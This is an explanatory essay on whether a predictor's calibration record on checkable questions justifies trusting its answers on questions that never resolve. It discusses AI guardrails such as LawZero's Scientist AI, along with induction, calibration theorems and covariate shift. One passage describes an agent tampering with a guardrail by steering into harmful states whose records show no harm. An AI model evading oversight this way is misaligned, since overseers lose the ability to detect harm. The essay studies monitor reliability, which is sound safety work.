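# Whether an AI predictor that is well calibrated on checkable questions can be trusted on uncheckable ones

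## Calibration, and questions whose answers never come in

A forecaster is well calibrated when the probabilities it states match how often the forecast events happen. If a weather service announces an 80% chance of rain on a hundred days, and it rains on about eighty of them, the service is well calibrated at 80%. The same test applies to a computer program that assigns probabilities to statements. Researchers can run the test only on checkable questions, those whose true answer the evaluator will learn by a procedure stated in advance. A question "resolves" when its answer arrives. A question is uncheckable if the evaluator will not learn the true answer, or will learn it too late to use it.

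Many of the questions people would most like to ask a very capable predictor can't be checked, such as whether the other side in a negotiation is bluffing, or whether a reactor would have failed if its operators had kept it running. A predictor can have an excellent record on rain, elections and football, but nobody can look up how well it does on questions like these. It is hard to say whether that record is a reason to trust its uncheckable answers, and the same problem arises with human experts. It now matters in practice for AI because some researchers want to use a predictor to veto dangerous actions.

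### Measuring calibration

A forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on five days and a 20% chance on five others. It rains on four of the 80% days and one of the 20% days. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated on these ten days because the stated probabilities match how often it rained.

A reliability diagram shows this graphically. The evaluator groups forecasts with similar stated probabilities and plots one point per group, with stated probability on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical axis. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal, as these two do. If a bolder forecaster had said 95% and 5% about the same days, the points would fall below the diagonal at the top end (95% stated, 80% observed) and above it at the bottom end (5% stated, 20% observed), a pattern typical of overconfidence.

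Expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number. The evaluator takes the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, then averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size. Confidence here means the probability the forecaster gives to the answer they think more likely, so a 5% chance of rain counts as 95% confidence in a dry day. The bold forecaster picked the more likely answer correctly on eight days out of ten at 95% confidence, which gives an ECE of 0.15. Overconfidence is mean confidence minus accuracy, which is also 0.15 here, and a negative value means underconfidence. The two measures agree here only because the forecaster is not underconfident in any group. A forecaster who is right 80% of the time when 90% confident, and right 70% of the time when 60% confident, with equally many answers of each kind, has zero overconfidence on average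 but an ECE of 0.10.

Ten forecasts are also far too few to tell whether an 80% forecast is accurate or inflated. If the true chance of rain is exactly 80% on each of five days, the chance of exactly four wet days is only about 41%, and the chance of five is about 33%.

A deeper weakness is that a forecaster can be calibrated without telling wet days from dry ones. A forecaster who knows that rain falls on half the days of the season could say 50% every morning without looking at the sky. Rain fell on five of the ten days, so the single point on the diagram would sit on the diagonal and the ECE would be zero. The forecasts would be perfectly calibrated but useless to someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Anyone who knows the base rate, the overall frequency of the event, can be calibrated by repeating it.

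The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, reflects both qualities. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. For the 80%/20% forecaster, the eight days when the likelier outcome happened contribute 0.2² = 0.04 each and the two when it did not contribute 0.8² = 0.64 each, for an average of 0.16.

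| Forecaster | Stated for the five likelier days | Stated for the other five | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated and informative | 80% | 20% | 0 | 0.16 |
| Overconfident | 95% | 5% | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Base rate only | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |

The overconfident forecaster has the worst ECE in the table but still beats the base-rate forecaster on the Brier score, because its forecasts contain information about which days will be wet.

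The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the lowest, and therefore best, expected score by stating its true belief. Suppose it believes that rain has probability *p* and says *q*. Its expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which rearranges to (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The second term does not depend on *q*, and the first is smallest when *q* = *p*. A score that averaged absolute differences instead of squared ones would not have this property. A forecaster who believed 70% would expect a score of 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, so it would do best to exaggerate.

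Calculating any of these numbers requires known outcomes, and each is an average over a particular set of questions. Calibration therefore describes a forecaster's performance on that set. A system could be well calibrated on one class of questions and badly calibrated on another (selective miscalibration), and an average over the first class alone would not reveal it.

### Why an answer may never come

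The reasons why answers fail to arrive matter, because patience or money turns some uncheckable questions into checkable ones and does nothing for others.

Some answers will come too late to be useful. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) uses the statement that it rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030 as an example of a well-defined claim whose truth value nobody yet knows. That claim can be checked in a few years. Whether a waste repository will leak before the year 3000 is the same type of question, but the answer could take almost a thousand years, and anyone who must license the repository now has to decide without it.

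Other answers could be found but would take too much money or work. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) would like a predictor to answer questions such as whether a given drug treats a given lung disease. A clinical trial would settle it, but nobody can run a trial for each of ten thousand candidate compounds, so for most of them the prediction is all anyone will have. An evaluator with a budget can run trials on a random sample of the compounds and estimate how good the predictions are for the whole set. Mathematics and code have a similar problem, since a statement may follow from known facts by a deduction too long for anyone to carry out.

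Questions about what would have happened otherwise are harder. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a predictor that estimates the likely harm of a software patch an AI agent proposes to deploy. If the operators hold the patch back, they cannot observe whether it would have taken the service down. Engineers can approximate the outcome by installing the patch on a test copy of the system, if the copy is faithful enough. They could also let a random fraction of suspicious patches through and count the outages, which would show how often such patches do damage, but not whether any particular patch they held back would have done so. Neither method suits a harm that nobody would risk on purpose.

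Questions about what goes on inside a mind, such as whether an employee who deleted files was trying to hide something, are also hard to check. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues class the intentions, thoughts and beliefs of agents as unobservable, and say that the best anyone can generally do is infer their probability. A diary or confession partly resolves a few such questions, although a confession is itself a statement by an agent with motives. Experimenters can also build cases where they know the intention because they assigned it, but these test the predictor on staged intentions instead of natural ones.

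Finally, some questions are too vague for any fact to settle, such as whether red is the best colour. The remedy is to rewrite the question, which changes its meaning. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues offers two replacements for the sentence about red. The first, that Yoshua Bengio said "Red is the best color", can be checked with a recording. The second, that Yoshua prefers red over other colours, is definite enough to be true or false, but it concerns a preference, so the rewriting has replaced a vague question with a hidden one.

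Real questions often belong under more than one of these headings. For example, overseers who block an AI agent's plan might ask whether it would have done serious harm over the next twenty years. That question is counterfactual and concerns the distant future, and "serious harm" is vague until someone defines it.

### The Scientist AI and its guardrail

The Scientist AI is a design from LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded. Its core is the Predictor, a neural network that takes a statement and a context and returns the probability that the statement is true. Its training target is a Bayesian posterior, the set of probabilities that follow by Bayes' rule from a prior (the probabilities before any evidence) and a fixed dataset. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier and longer statement of the plan, explains that calibration on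 text would not be enough because a model can predict very well what people write, including lies and mistakes, without telling its user what is true. The designers therefore want to store most text as a record that some source made a claim, and to treat the truth of the claim as a latent statement, which the Predictor must infer because the data do not contain it. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues called the intended result "honest", meaning calibrated, fair and non-strategic. An honest Predictor can still be wrong because of thin data, a bad prior or too little computation. During training it gets no feedback about the effects of its answers in the world, so it has no incentive to shade them towards some outcome.

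The Predictor takes no actions, but its designers want to use it to check systems that do. In the 2025 version of this guardrail, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that another AI's proposed action violates at least one plausible reading of a safety rule, and rejects the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold. The 2026 version gives an exact rule for releasing the Predictor's own answers. Designers name a harmful event *H*. The Predictor estimates the probability of *H* with and without the answer's release, and the system converts both to log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). If releasing the answer raises the log-odds by a set amount α or more, the system withholds it. If the chance of harm is 2% with release and 1% without, the increase is about 0.70, so a guardrail with α at 0.5 would withhold the answer even though harm is unlikely either way.

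A guardrail like this affects which of its own predictions anyone can check. Suppose it reviews 1,000 proposed actions. It gives 960 of them a harm probability of 0.5% and lets them through, and gives the other 40 a probability of 30% and blocks them. If the low estimates are calibrated, about five of the 960 actions will do harm, and in time the operators can count them. If the high estimates are calibrated, about twelve of the blocked actions would have done harm. But the true number could be anything from zero to forty, and the operators' records would look the same, because none of the blocked actions took place. On a reliability diagram, every point above the blocking threshold is missing. Banks have the same problem with lending, because they never find out whether an applicant they turned down would have repaid.

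Underestimates of harm are also easier to detect than overestimates. A guardrail that underestimates harm lets bad actions through, and some of the damage will be noticeable. One that overestimates harm blocks good actions, but its safety record looks perfect, so its operators have little reason to look for the mistake.

Even when a guardrail allows an action, we may not learn whether it caused harm, because the harm may come years later or nobody may trace it back to the action. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) allows for the case where the data never record whether harm occurred, so a separate and possibly unreliable specification has to judge it. The paper also describes how an agent might tamper with the guardrail by steering into states where harm has happened but the record shows none. The question then appears to be resolved,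 but the recorded answer is false.

The 2026 rule creates another difficulty because it compares two futures, one with the answer released and one without, and only one of them happens. The same problem arises in training, where the designers plan to ask how probable an event would be if the Predictor gave a particular answer. Fornasiere and colleagues say that evaluating such counterfactuals accurately remains an open problem.

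Guardrail designers can respond by using pessimistic estimates of risk. The 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues looks for a theory that is both plausible and alarming, and uses its estimate as an upper bound on the true risk, instead of averaging the harm probability over all theories that fit the data. The paper's illustration is a committee of wise people with different theories, one of whom is right, though no one knows which. Going by the member who predicts the most harm is safe but overcautious. Because the estimate is deliberately too high, calibration is the wrong test for it. But someone still has to decide which theories are plausible enough to count, and that judgment depends on probabilities from the same inference.

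The central question is how far good calibration on the checked questions supports trusting the probabilities a guardrail relies on. The designers have reason for optimism, because the Predictor would aim at the same posterior whether or not anyone ever learns the answer. Their safety theorem does not settle the question. It limits the chance that training yields a Predictor whose errors combine to cause a chosen harm, and Bengio and colleagues state in the 2026 paper that whether the posterior itself reflects the relevant hazards is a separate question.

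Direct evidence about a Scientist AI is scarce. The July 2026 paper is theoretical and leaves empirical validation of its caution measures to future work. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues wrote that the system was being built, with each component tested at increasing scales. Most existing measurements come from human forecasters and ordinary language models. *Latent Coherence* (2026), for example, tests whether the probabilities stated by frontier language models obey the laws of probability, using models that had none of the Scientist AI's training.

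As a short-term step, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes adapting existing language models into guardrails, and measurements on language models are fairly relevant to those. The full Predictor would start from a randomly initialised network and train on data in a different format, so results from language models bear on it only indirectly, and results from people even more indirectly.

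## What a good record on checked questions can show about unchecked ones

Suppose a predictor has answered ten thousand checkable questions and its probabilities matched the outcomes. Trusting it on a question that will never resolve requires a further premise, that the predictor does about as well on such questions as on checked ones. David Hume questioned this kind of premise in his *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), asking what argument entitles people to trust past experience and "make it the standard of our future judgment".

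Hume considered two kinds of argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* explains. A demonstrative argument works by logic alone. It can't help here, because a predictor could do well on every checked question and badly on all the others without contradiction. A probable argument draws on experience. Even if forecasters with good records have usually gone on doing well, this is a reason to expect the same of the next forecaster only if the past is a guide to the future, which is the point in question.

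Hume accepted that people draw such conclusions, and in daily life they can mostly ignore the problem because experience keeps correcting them. If a weather forecaster becomes less accurate, viewers notice within a season. Uncheckable questions provide no such correction. The circularity is also worse for them, because whenever a good record has turned out to be a good guide, somebody eventually learned the answers, so none of those cases involved a question that stayed open.

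### Green, grue and reliable

The philosopher Nelson Goodman sharpened the difficulty in his 1950s book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. He defined a thing as "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two hypotheses imply different colours for emeralds that nobody examines before the date. The grue hypothesis doesn't require any emerald to change colour, because the unexamined ones would have been blue all along.

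We would expect a good record on checked questions whether the predictor is reliable on all questions or only on the ones people check, so we can't tell from the record which is true. The predictor could be reliable only on checked questions without noticing that anyone is checking or changing its behaviour, because the questions people manage to check might just be the ones it is good at.

Goodman's riddle has a good answer in the case of emeralds. Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, argues that the riddle needs a perfect symmetry between green and grue, and that ordinary facts usually break it. Traces of chromium or vanadium make emeralds green, and the date a miner digs one up has no effect on its chemistry. Facts like these give us a reason to prefer "green" to "grue".

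"Reliable only where checked" is a much more realistic hypothesis about predictors than "grue", so we can't dismiss it. Checkability can influence how good an answer is, because developers correct the answers they can check and leave the others alone. Human experts also learn mainly from the mistakes that come to light. We also have no general rule for telling good inductions from bad ones. According to an older version of the Stanford entry, the question of what distinguishes them "seems to have no rewarding general answer".

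A good record on many subjects is worth more than an equally long record on one, because it can rule out the possibility that the predictor is reliable on only a few subjects. If a predictor has only answered questions about weather and football, it may be reliable on those subjects and nowhere else. A good run on elections refutes that hypothesis, and a good run on drug trials refutes the hypothesis that it is reliable only on weather, football and elections. But no checked question can refute the hypothesis that the predictor is reliable only where it has been checked, because good results on each new subject are consistent with that hypothesis.

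### How far a record can raise trust

Bayes' rule shows how much a record is worth when two hypotheses fit it equally well. Suppose an evaluator thinks that a predictor is reliable everywhere with probability 0.3, reliable on checked questions only with probability 0.1, and unreliable everywhere with probability 0.6. The predictor then earns a good record. To keep the sums simple, assume that a predictor with either kind of reliability is certain to earn such a record, and that an unreliable one would do so by luck one time in a hundred. (For comparison, a predictor whose "90%" statements come true only 70% of the time has a chance of just under 1% of getting 27 or more right out of 30.)

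The evaluator multiplies each prior by the chance of the record and divides by the total of the products, which is 0.406.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of the record | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable everywhere | 0.30 | 1 | 0.300 | 0.74 |
| Reliable on checked questions only | 0.10 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.25 |
| Unreliable everywhere | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.01 |

The checked record has raised trust on unchecked questions from 0.30 to 0.74, so it does show a good deal about them. But the gain comes entirely from making "unreliable everywhere" improbable, and that hypothesis is now so improbable that more good results can add little. Another ten thousand would shrink the 0.006 to practically zero and raise trust to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, which is the limit. "Reliable everywhere" started out three times as probable as "reliable on checked questions only", and because both make the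 record equally likely, the ratio stays 3 to 1 however long the record gets.

The ceiling depends on the evaluator's priors. Someone who swaps them, giving 0.1 to "reliable everywhere" and 0.3 to "reliable on checked questions only", ends up at 0.25 for "reliable everywhere" after the same record and can't go above that. Both evaluators are now about 98.5% sure that the predictor is reliable on checked questions, but one is three times as confident as the other that it is reliable on unchecked ones, and more checking won't narrow that difference.

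The remaining doubt can matter a great deal for a guardrail. Suppose the guardrail gives a proposed action a 0.5% chance of harm, and nobody will find out whether that was right. Suppose also that, if the predictor is unreliable on such questions, 10% of the actions it rates at 0.5% do harm. An evaluator whose trust is 0.74 should then put the chance of harm at 0.74 × 0.5% + 0.26 × 10%, or about 3%, which is six times the guardrail's estimate. At the ceiling of 0.75, the chance of harm is still about 2.9%.

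To do better, the evaluator needs to shift the 3 to 1 ratio, which a longer record of the same sort would not do. One way is to find evidence that is more probable if the predictor is reliable everywhere than if it is reliable only where checked. If a finding were five times as probable under "reliable everywhere", the ratio would become 15 to 1 and the ceiling would rise to about 0.94. An argument can also shift the ratio by giving the evaluator a reason to revise the priors, for example by showing that the same inference mechanism produces the answers to both kinds of question.

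### Which past questions count as similar

The example above treats all unchecked questions as a single group, but in practice an evaluator has a particular question in mind. Suppose a predictor gives an 80% probability that an employee deleted some files to hide something. The evaluator could check how often the predictor's 80% statements about similar questions came true, but the question belongs to many classes, and the result depends on which one the evaluator picks. Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference-class problem.

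Suppose the predictor has made 1,000 checkable statements at 80% confidence, on all subjects, and 800 were true. Fifty concerned people's motives, and 31 of those (62%) were true. Four concerned employees accused of destroying records, and three of those were true. The whole set suggests that the predictor is well calibrated, but the statements about motives suggest that it is overconfident on that subject, since fifty cases are enough to put the true rate between about 48% and 76%. The four cases about accused employees are too few to show anything. A narrower class is more similar to the unchecked question but contains fewer examples, and the record doesn't determine how narrow the class should be.

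*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) discusses an old proposal to define the true chance of rain on a given day as the share of wet days among all days identical to it in every relevant respect. Dawid doubted that selecting such days is meaningful in practice, or that different forecasters would agree on the selection. Calibration avoids this problem by grouping days by forecast instead of by weather conditions. But the problem returns when someone applies the average to a new question, because they have to decide that the new question belongs with the old ones. Some uncheckable questions may have no similar checked questions at all. Statisticians call the requirement that similar checked questions exist "overlap", and their guarantees depend on it.

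Even when similar questions have resolved, the reason they resolved can distort the record. Suppose a predictor gives a 60% probability that the employee is hiding something in each of 100 cases, and 60 of the employees are, so it is perfectly calibrated. Half of those 60 later confess, and the other 70 cases stay open. The evaluator's record then contains only the 30 confessions, and the predictor looks badly underconfident. If only innocent employees had cleared their names, the same predictor would have looked badly overconfident. Dawid's calibration theorem excludes this situation because it requires a rule for selecting test questions that does not depend on the outcome, though the rule may use anything known beforehand.

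### Why a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated

A forecaster is coherent if its probabilities obey the laws of probability. Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster must expect to be well calibrated, provided it learns each outcome before making its next forecast.

In Dawid's setting, a forecaster states a probability every day for an event the next day. The probabilities all come from one fixed distribution, and the forecaster updates on everything it has seen, including how its earlier forecasts turned out. An evaluator chooses a test set by any rule that respects the condition above, such as "all days when the forecast was close to 30%" or "all days after a wet day". If the test set keeps growing, the forecaster must assign probability 1 to the claim that the gap between its average forecast and the actual frequency on that set will shrink to zero.

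The proof uses the fact that a forecast is the average value of the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none), given what the forecaster knows. So by the forecaster's own probabilities, the next error will be zero on average, whatever the earlier errors were. Such errors tend to cancel out, so their mean shrinks toward zero as the days go by.

The theorem concerns what the forecaster believes about itself, and Dawid found it troubling. Suppose a forecaster gives a median for each day's maximum temperature, and the temperature turns out higher on 80% of days. If the forecaster is coherent, it must still give a 50% probability to the temperature exceeding tomorrow's median. It must also have been certain at the start that such a long run of one-sided errors would not happen. Dawid concluded that people should treat their own probabilities as provisionally as they would a statistical program's, and revise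 them when they fail, even though the revision is incoherent. Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with Dawid's paper, did not object to the theorem but stressed how little coherence requires. Someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent.

This applies to any predictor designed to approximate a Bayesian posterior, as the Scientist AI's Predictor is. If it computed that posterior exactly, it would assign a high probability to being well calibrated on questions with feedback, but that probability would be just as high if its prior were bad.

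A coherent forecaster that gets no feedback may not expect to be calibrated. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) considers a set of events that the forecaster treats as exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't affect its probabilities. If the forecaster never learns the outcomes, it expects to be calibrated on these events only if it regards them as independent.

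For example, suppose a forecaster has a hundred reports from one informant and thinks it equally likely that he always tells the truth and that he always lies. The coherent probability for each report is 50%. But the forecaster knows in advance that either all the reports are true or none are, so the share of true reports will be 100% or 0%. If it could check the first report, it would get the other 99 right. If it can't check any, it will be miscalibrated on the whole set without any mistake in reasoning.

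Errors on uncheckable questions about the intentions of AI agents could easily be correlated, because one wrong idea about how agents deceive would affect all the answers. Harrison (1977), in *Independence and Calibration in Decision Analysis*, argued more generally that someone who is unsure of their own calibration should never treat two events as independent. The height of the Eiffel Tower and the freezing point of mercury are unrelated, but one person's estimates of both may share that person's overconfidence. So if a predictor has a fault that affects its uncheckable answers, the errors may not cancel out over many questions.

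### Calibration without knowledge

*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proves that a forecaster that knows nothing about the subject can become calibrated, whatever the outcomes, as long as it can randomize its forecasts. This result seems to undermine calibration records altogether.

Forecasting can be treated as a game against an opponent who may choose the weather to make the forecaster look bad. A forecaster who doesn't randomize loses. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) gives the example of a world in which it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%, so low forecasts are always followed by rain and high ones never are. Oakes (1985) had already shown how to construct a world that defeats any given forecasting rule. But if the forecaster chooses between forecasts at random, the opponent can't know the exact forecast in advance, and the forecaster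 can bring its probabilities as close as it likes to the actual frequencies.

*A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* (Foster, 1999) gives a simple method for calibrated forecasting. A rain forecaster divides the range from 0 to 100% into equal intervals, states the midpoint of one of them each time, and tracks how often rain followed each forecast. If the frequency for some midpoint lies inside its interval, the forecaster uses that midpoint again. Otherwise, there must be two neighbouring intervals with opposite errors, too much rain after the lower forecast and too little after the higher one. The forecaster picks one of the two at random, with odds that depend on the sizes of the errors.

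The simplest version has only two intervals, and the forecaster always says 25% or 75%. For example, after 100 days it might have used each forecast 50 times, with rain on 29 of the 25% days (58%, when it should be at most 50%) and on 22 of the 75% days (44%, when it should be at least 50%). The errors are 8 and 6 percentage points, so the forecaster next says 75% with probability 8/14 and 25% with probability 6/14. If it rains, a forecast of 75% improves the record and a forecast of 25% worsens it. If it stays dry, the reverse is true. With these probabilities, the expected improvement and worsening approximately cancel whether or not it rains. Over time the errors shrink towards zero. Finer intervals give better calibration, and twenty are enough to bring the average gap below 5 percentage points eventually.

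This method uses no information about clouds or air pressure. Foster and Hart say that "backcasting" would be a better word than forecasting, because the forecaster is only repairing its past record. They also say that well-calibrated forecasters shouldn't surprise us, since calibration is so easy to achieve, but they don't claim that real forecasters deliberately use such methods.

But the method needs outcomes to update its tallies. Once outcomes stop arriving, the forecaster either repeats the same midpoint or picks randomly between the same two midpoints with fixed odds, whatever the question is. Its forecasts on unchecked questions would be worthless despite its perfect calibration on checked ones. A calibration record alone therefore doesn't prove that a forecaster understands anything.

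Tougher tests of the same type don't solve the problem. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) describes a forecaster who says 50% every day while the weather repeats two dry days and two wet ones. The forecasts match the frequencies over all days, over odd days and over even days. They fail a check of the days that follow two dry ones, which are always wet. An evaluator could add that check and many others, but a randomizing forecaster can satisfy any list of such checks that a computer could carry out. Sandroni extended the result to every test that gives a verdict after a finite number of forecasts and almost always passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. A forecaster who knows nothing can pass these tests too, which *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) calls passing "ignorantly".

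Comparing several forecasters can help distinguish informed ones from ignorant ones. Feinberg and Stewart (2008) proposed a test that checks whether each forecaster is calibrated given what the others predicted. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities always passes, and ignorant forecasters fail in all but a small set of possible worlds. However, this test also needs the outcomes, so it can't be run on uncheckable questions.

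These theorems weaken the evidence from a real predictor's record less than they might seem to. They concern a forecaster who gets feedback after every question, whereas a language model with frozen weights can't adjust to earlier outcomes as it answers a batch of new questions. If its probabilities match the outcomes, it must be because of something it learned earlier. The Brier score is also harder to game than calibration. It is the sum of a calibration term and a refinement term, which depends on how informative the forecasts are. The randomizing forecaster drives the calibration term to zero but does nothing to improve the refinement term. A predictor that clearly beats the base-rate forecaster on the Brier score therefore has information about the questions. Sandroni's theorem doesn't cover a test that demands a low Brier score, because such a test would fail a forecaster who correctly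 gives 50% to every toss of a fair coin.

Developers can apply a more ordinary procedure to any model to produce calibration without understanding. Dawid mentions the common suggestion that if it rains on only 20% of a forecaster's "30%" days, the user should read 30% as 20%. An evaluator can correct every stated probability this way and get a good reliability diagram, although the forecaster has learned nothing. Evaluators calculate the correction from checked questions and cannot calculate a separate one for uncheckable questions.

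### Explaining the record

The most natural reply to the sceptic is that a good record needs an explanation. If a predictor has been right about thousands of varied questions, and its forecasts are informative as well as calibrated, luck is not a serious possibility. The best explanation is that it has learned something about how the world works, and this knowledge should also help with questions that nobody can check. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation. On this view, it is a worse explanation to say that the predictor is reliable only where checked, because that also requires some reason why checking should make a difference.

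This is a fair argument against grue-like hypotheses with no mechanism behind them. It is weaker when there is a plausible mechanism, as there is for predictors, because training on checked answers could have produced skills specific to checkable questions. The explanation also applies only to questions that depend on the knowledge it postulates. The best explanation of a meteorologist's record is that she understands the weather, which doesn't imply that she can tell when a colleague is lying. If a predictor has a good record on weather, elections and medicine, we can explain that record just as well by assuming that it understands those subjects as by assuming that it understands everything, and the first assumption is smaller. The argument is much stronger if hidden intentions and unseen harms depend on the same knowledge as the checked questions, but that has to be established separately.

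The philosopher Gerhard Schurz offers a different answer to Hume, called meta-induction. He argues that a certain way of using predictions is optimal whether or not the world is orderly, but he doesn't try to prove that induction is reliable. The meta-inductivist tracks how well each available prediction method has done and combines their forecasts, giving more weight to the successful ones. In the long run this does nearly as well as the best available method, even if that method isn't inductive.

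The guarantee is mathematical and doesn't assume that the future resembles the past, so the argument isn't circular in Hume's sense. In one standard version, with losses between 0 and 1, meta-induction's average loss after *T* questions exceeds that of the best of *n* methods by at most √(ln *n* / (2*T*)). With ten methods and a thousand questions, this bound is about 0.034. Schurz adds that, because inductive methods have done better than their rivals so far, meta-induction now supports using them.

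But the guarantee limits the loss only on questions that resolve. Suppose two predictors have identical records on checked questions, and the meta-inductivist gives them equal weight. On an uncheckable question, one puts the chance of harm at 2% and the other at 40%, which gives a combined forecast of 21%. No outcome will ever show which was closer, so the weights stay equal for every uncheckable question that follows. A meta-inductivist could in principle score the policy of trusting good records on open questions, but only by using questions that were open when the predictors answered them and resolved afterwards.

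## Statistical guarantees when the unchecked questions differ from the checked ones

If the unchecked questions are of the same kinds as the checked ones but in different proportions, and the predictor does equally well on a given kind whether or not anyone checks it, an evaluator can work out how well it does on the unchecked questions without knowing any of their answers. The calculation is short, but questions that never resolve tend to violate these conditions.

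### Correcting for a different mix of questions

A covariate is a feature that an evaluator can see before knowing the answer, such as a question's subject or difficulty. Under covariate shift, the mix of features differs between two sets of questions, but the chance of each answer, given the features, stays the same. For example, two hospitals may treat patients of different ages, but a 70-year-old with a given scan is equally likely to have the disease at either.

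Suppose a predictor has answered 1,000 checked questions, 900 easy and 100 hard. Its overconfidence is zero on the easy ones and 0.20 on the hard ones, so the average is only 0.02. The unchecked questions are 20% easy and 80% hard. If the predictor is equally overconfident on each kind of unchecked question, its average overconfidence there is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.16, eight times the average on the checked questions.

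Importance weighting reaches this result by giving each checked question a weight, its kind's frequency among the unchecked questions divided by its frequency among the checked ones. An easy question gets 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, and a hard one gets 0.8/0.1 = 8. To see why this works, let *p*(*x*) be the share of kind *x* among the checked questions, *q*(*x*) its share among the unchecked ones, and *d*(*x*) the predictor's overconfidence on that kind. Then

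overconfidence on unchecked questions = Σ *q*(*x*) *d*(*x*) = Σ *p*(*x*) · [*q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*)] · *d*(*x*).

The last expression is an average over the checked questions, each weighted by *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*). The derivation uses the same *d*(*x*) for both sets, which is the covariate shift assumption. It also divides by *p*(*x*), so every kind of question that occurs among the unchecked ones must also occur among the checked ones, which is called the overlap condition.

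Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, derive the same identity for any loss that is an average over questions, including the Brier score. ECE needs one more step because it takes absolute gaps between groups' confidence and accuracy. The evaluator computes the weighted share of true answers within each confidence group and then compares it with the stated confidence. Only the accuracy has to be estimated, because the evaluator can get the stated confidences by asking the predictor the unchecked questions.

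Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because the result now depends mostly on a few questions. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 1,000² / (900 × 0.22² + 100 × 8²), or about 155. If the predictor is right on 90% of the easy questions and 60% of the hard ones, the estimate of 0.16 has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.08, compared with ±0.02 for the raw average. If the record had contained only 10 hard questions and 990 easy ones, each hard question would have a weight of 80 and the effective sample size would be about 16.

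### Why the mix matters even at a single confidence level

A change in the mix of questions can spoil calibration even if the individual questions stay the same. If a predictor's 80% statements come true 90% of the time on elections and 70% of the time on people's motives, they are calibrated on an even mix of the two but overconfident by 10 percentage points on motives alone.

Pampari and Ermon built an artificial case of this sort with known probabilities. They trained a classifier on source data (the set with answers) and corrected it with a standard method until it was calibrated there. Among source cases where it stated a probability between 70% and 80%, the event happened 70% to 80% of the time. Among target cases (the shifted set) in the same band, the event happened nearly 100% of the time. The corrected classifier was worse calibrated on the target data than the uncorrected one.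 When they repeated the correction with importance weights, the result was close to what they got by using the target answers.

A predictor can stay calibrated under covariate shift. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026) derives a necessary and sufficient condition for this, which is weaker than requiring the checked and unchecked questions to have the same mix of kinds. For example, a predictor that states the true chance for every kind of question stays calibrated however the kinds are mixed.

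Multicalibration, which falls between this ideal and calibration on average, requires a predictor to be calibrated within each of many overlapping groups of questions. According to *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026), a predictor trained this way can remain calibrated on target sets that nobody specified in advance, provided that some combination of the groups can closely approximate the importance weights. In the example, checking the 80% statements separately for elections and motives would have exposed the problem. But an evaluator can only include groups that contain checked questions.

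### What the guarantees promise

In practice nobody has a list of question kinds and their frequencies, so evaluators must estimate the weights. *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Park, Bastani and colleagues, 2020) trains a second classifier to predict, from a question's features alone, whether it came from the checked or the unchecked set. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of both and gives a question probability *g* of being checked, the question's weight is (1 − *g*)/*g*. Hard questions in the example above are eight times as common among the unchecked questions, so for them *g* is 1/9 and the weight is 8.

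Their theorem sets an upper limit on the predictor's mean squared calibration error on the target questions, assuming covariate shift and weights no larger than *U*. The first part of the limit is the squared error on the checked questions, weighted for the new mix, plus half the unweighted squared error. The second part is a penalty for mistakes in the second classifier, multiplied by (1 + *U*)⁴.

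That multiplier makes the theorem hard to use to certify calibration. With *U* = 8, it is 9⁴ = 6,561. If the second classifier's probabilities are off by one percentage point, the penalty is 0.01² × 6,561, or about 0.66, even though the proof treats the squared error as at most 1. The limit also includes uncertainty that no predictor could remove, so it is large even for perfectly calibrated forecasts of a fair coin. Park and colleagues use the limit mainly as a quantity for an algorithm to minimize, and in their experiments the resulting method was better calibrated under covariate shift than earlier ones.

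To keep the weights small, they also train the network to represent questions so that the checked and unchecked ones are hard to tell apart. This can hide a difference without removing it. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a counterexample showing that matching representations and a small error on the source data (here, the checked questions) don't guarantee a small error on the target data (the unchecked ones). A representation that blurs the distinction between questions about elections and questions about motives would keep the weights small, but the predictor could be just as bad at questions about motives as before.

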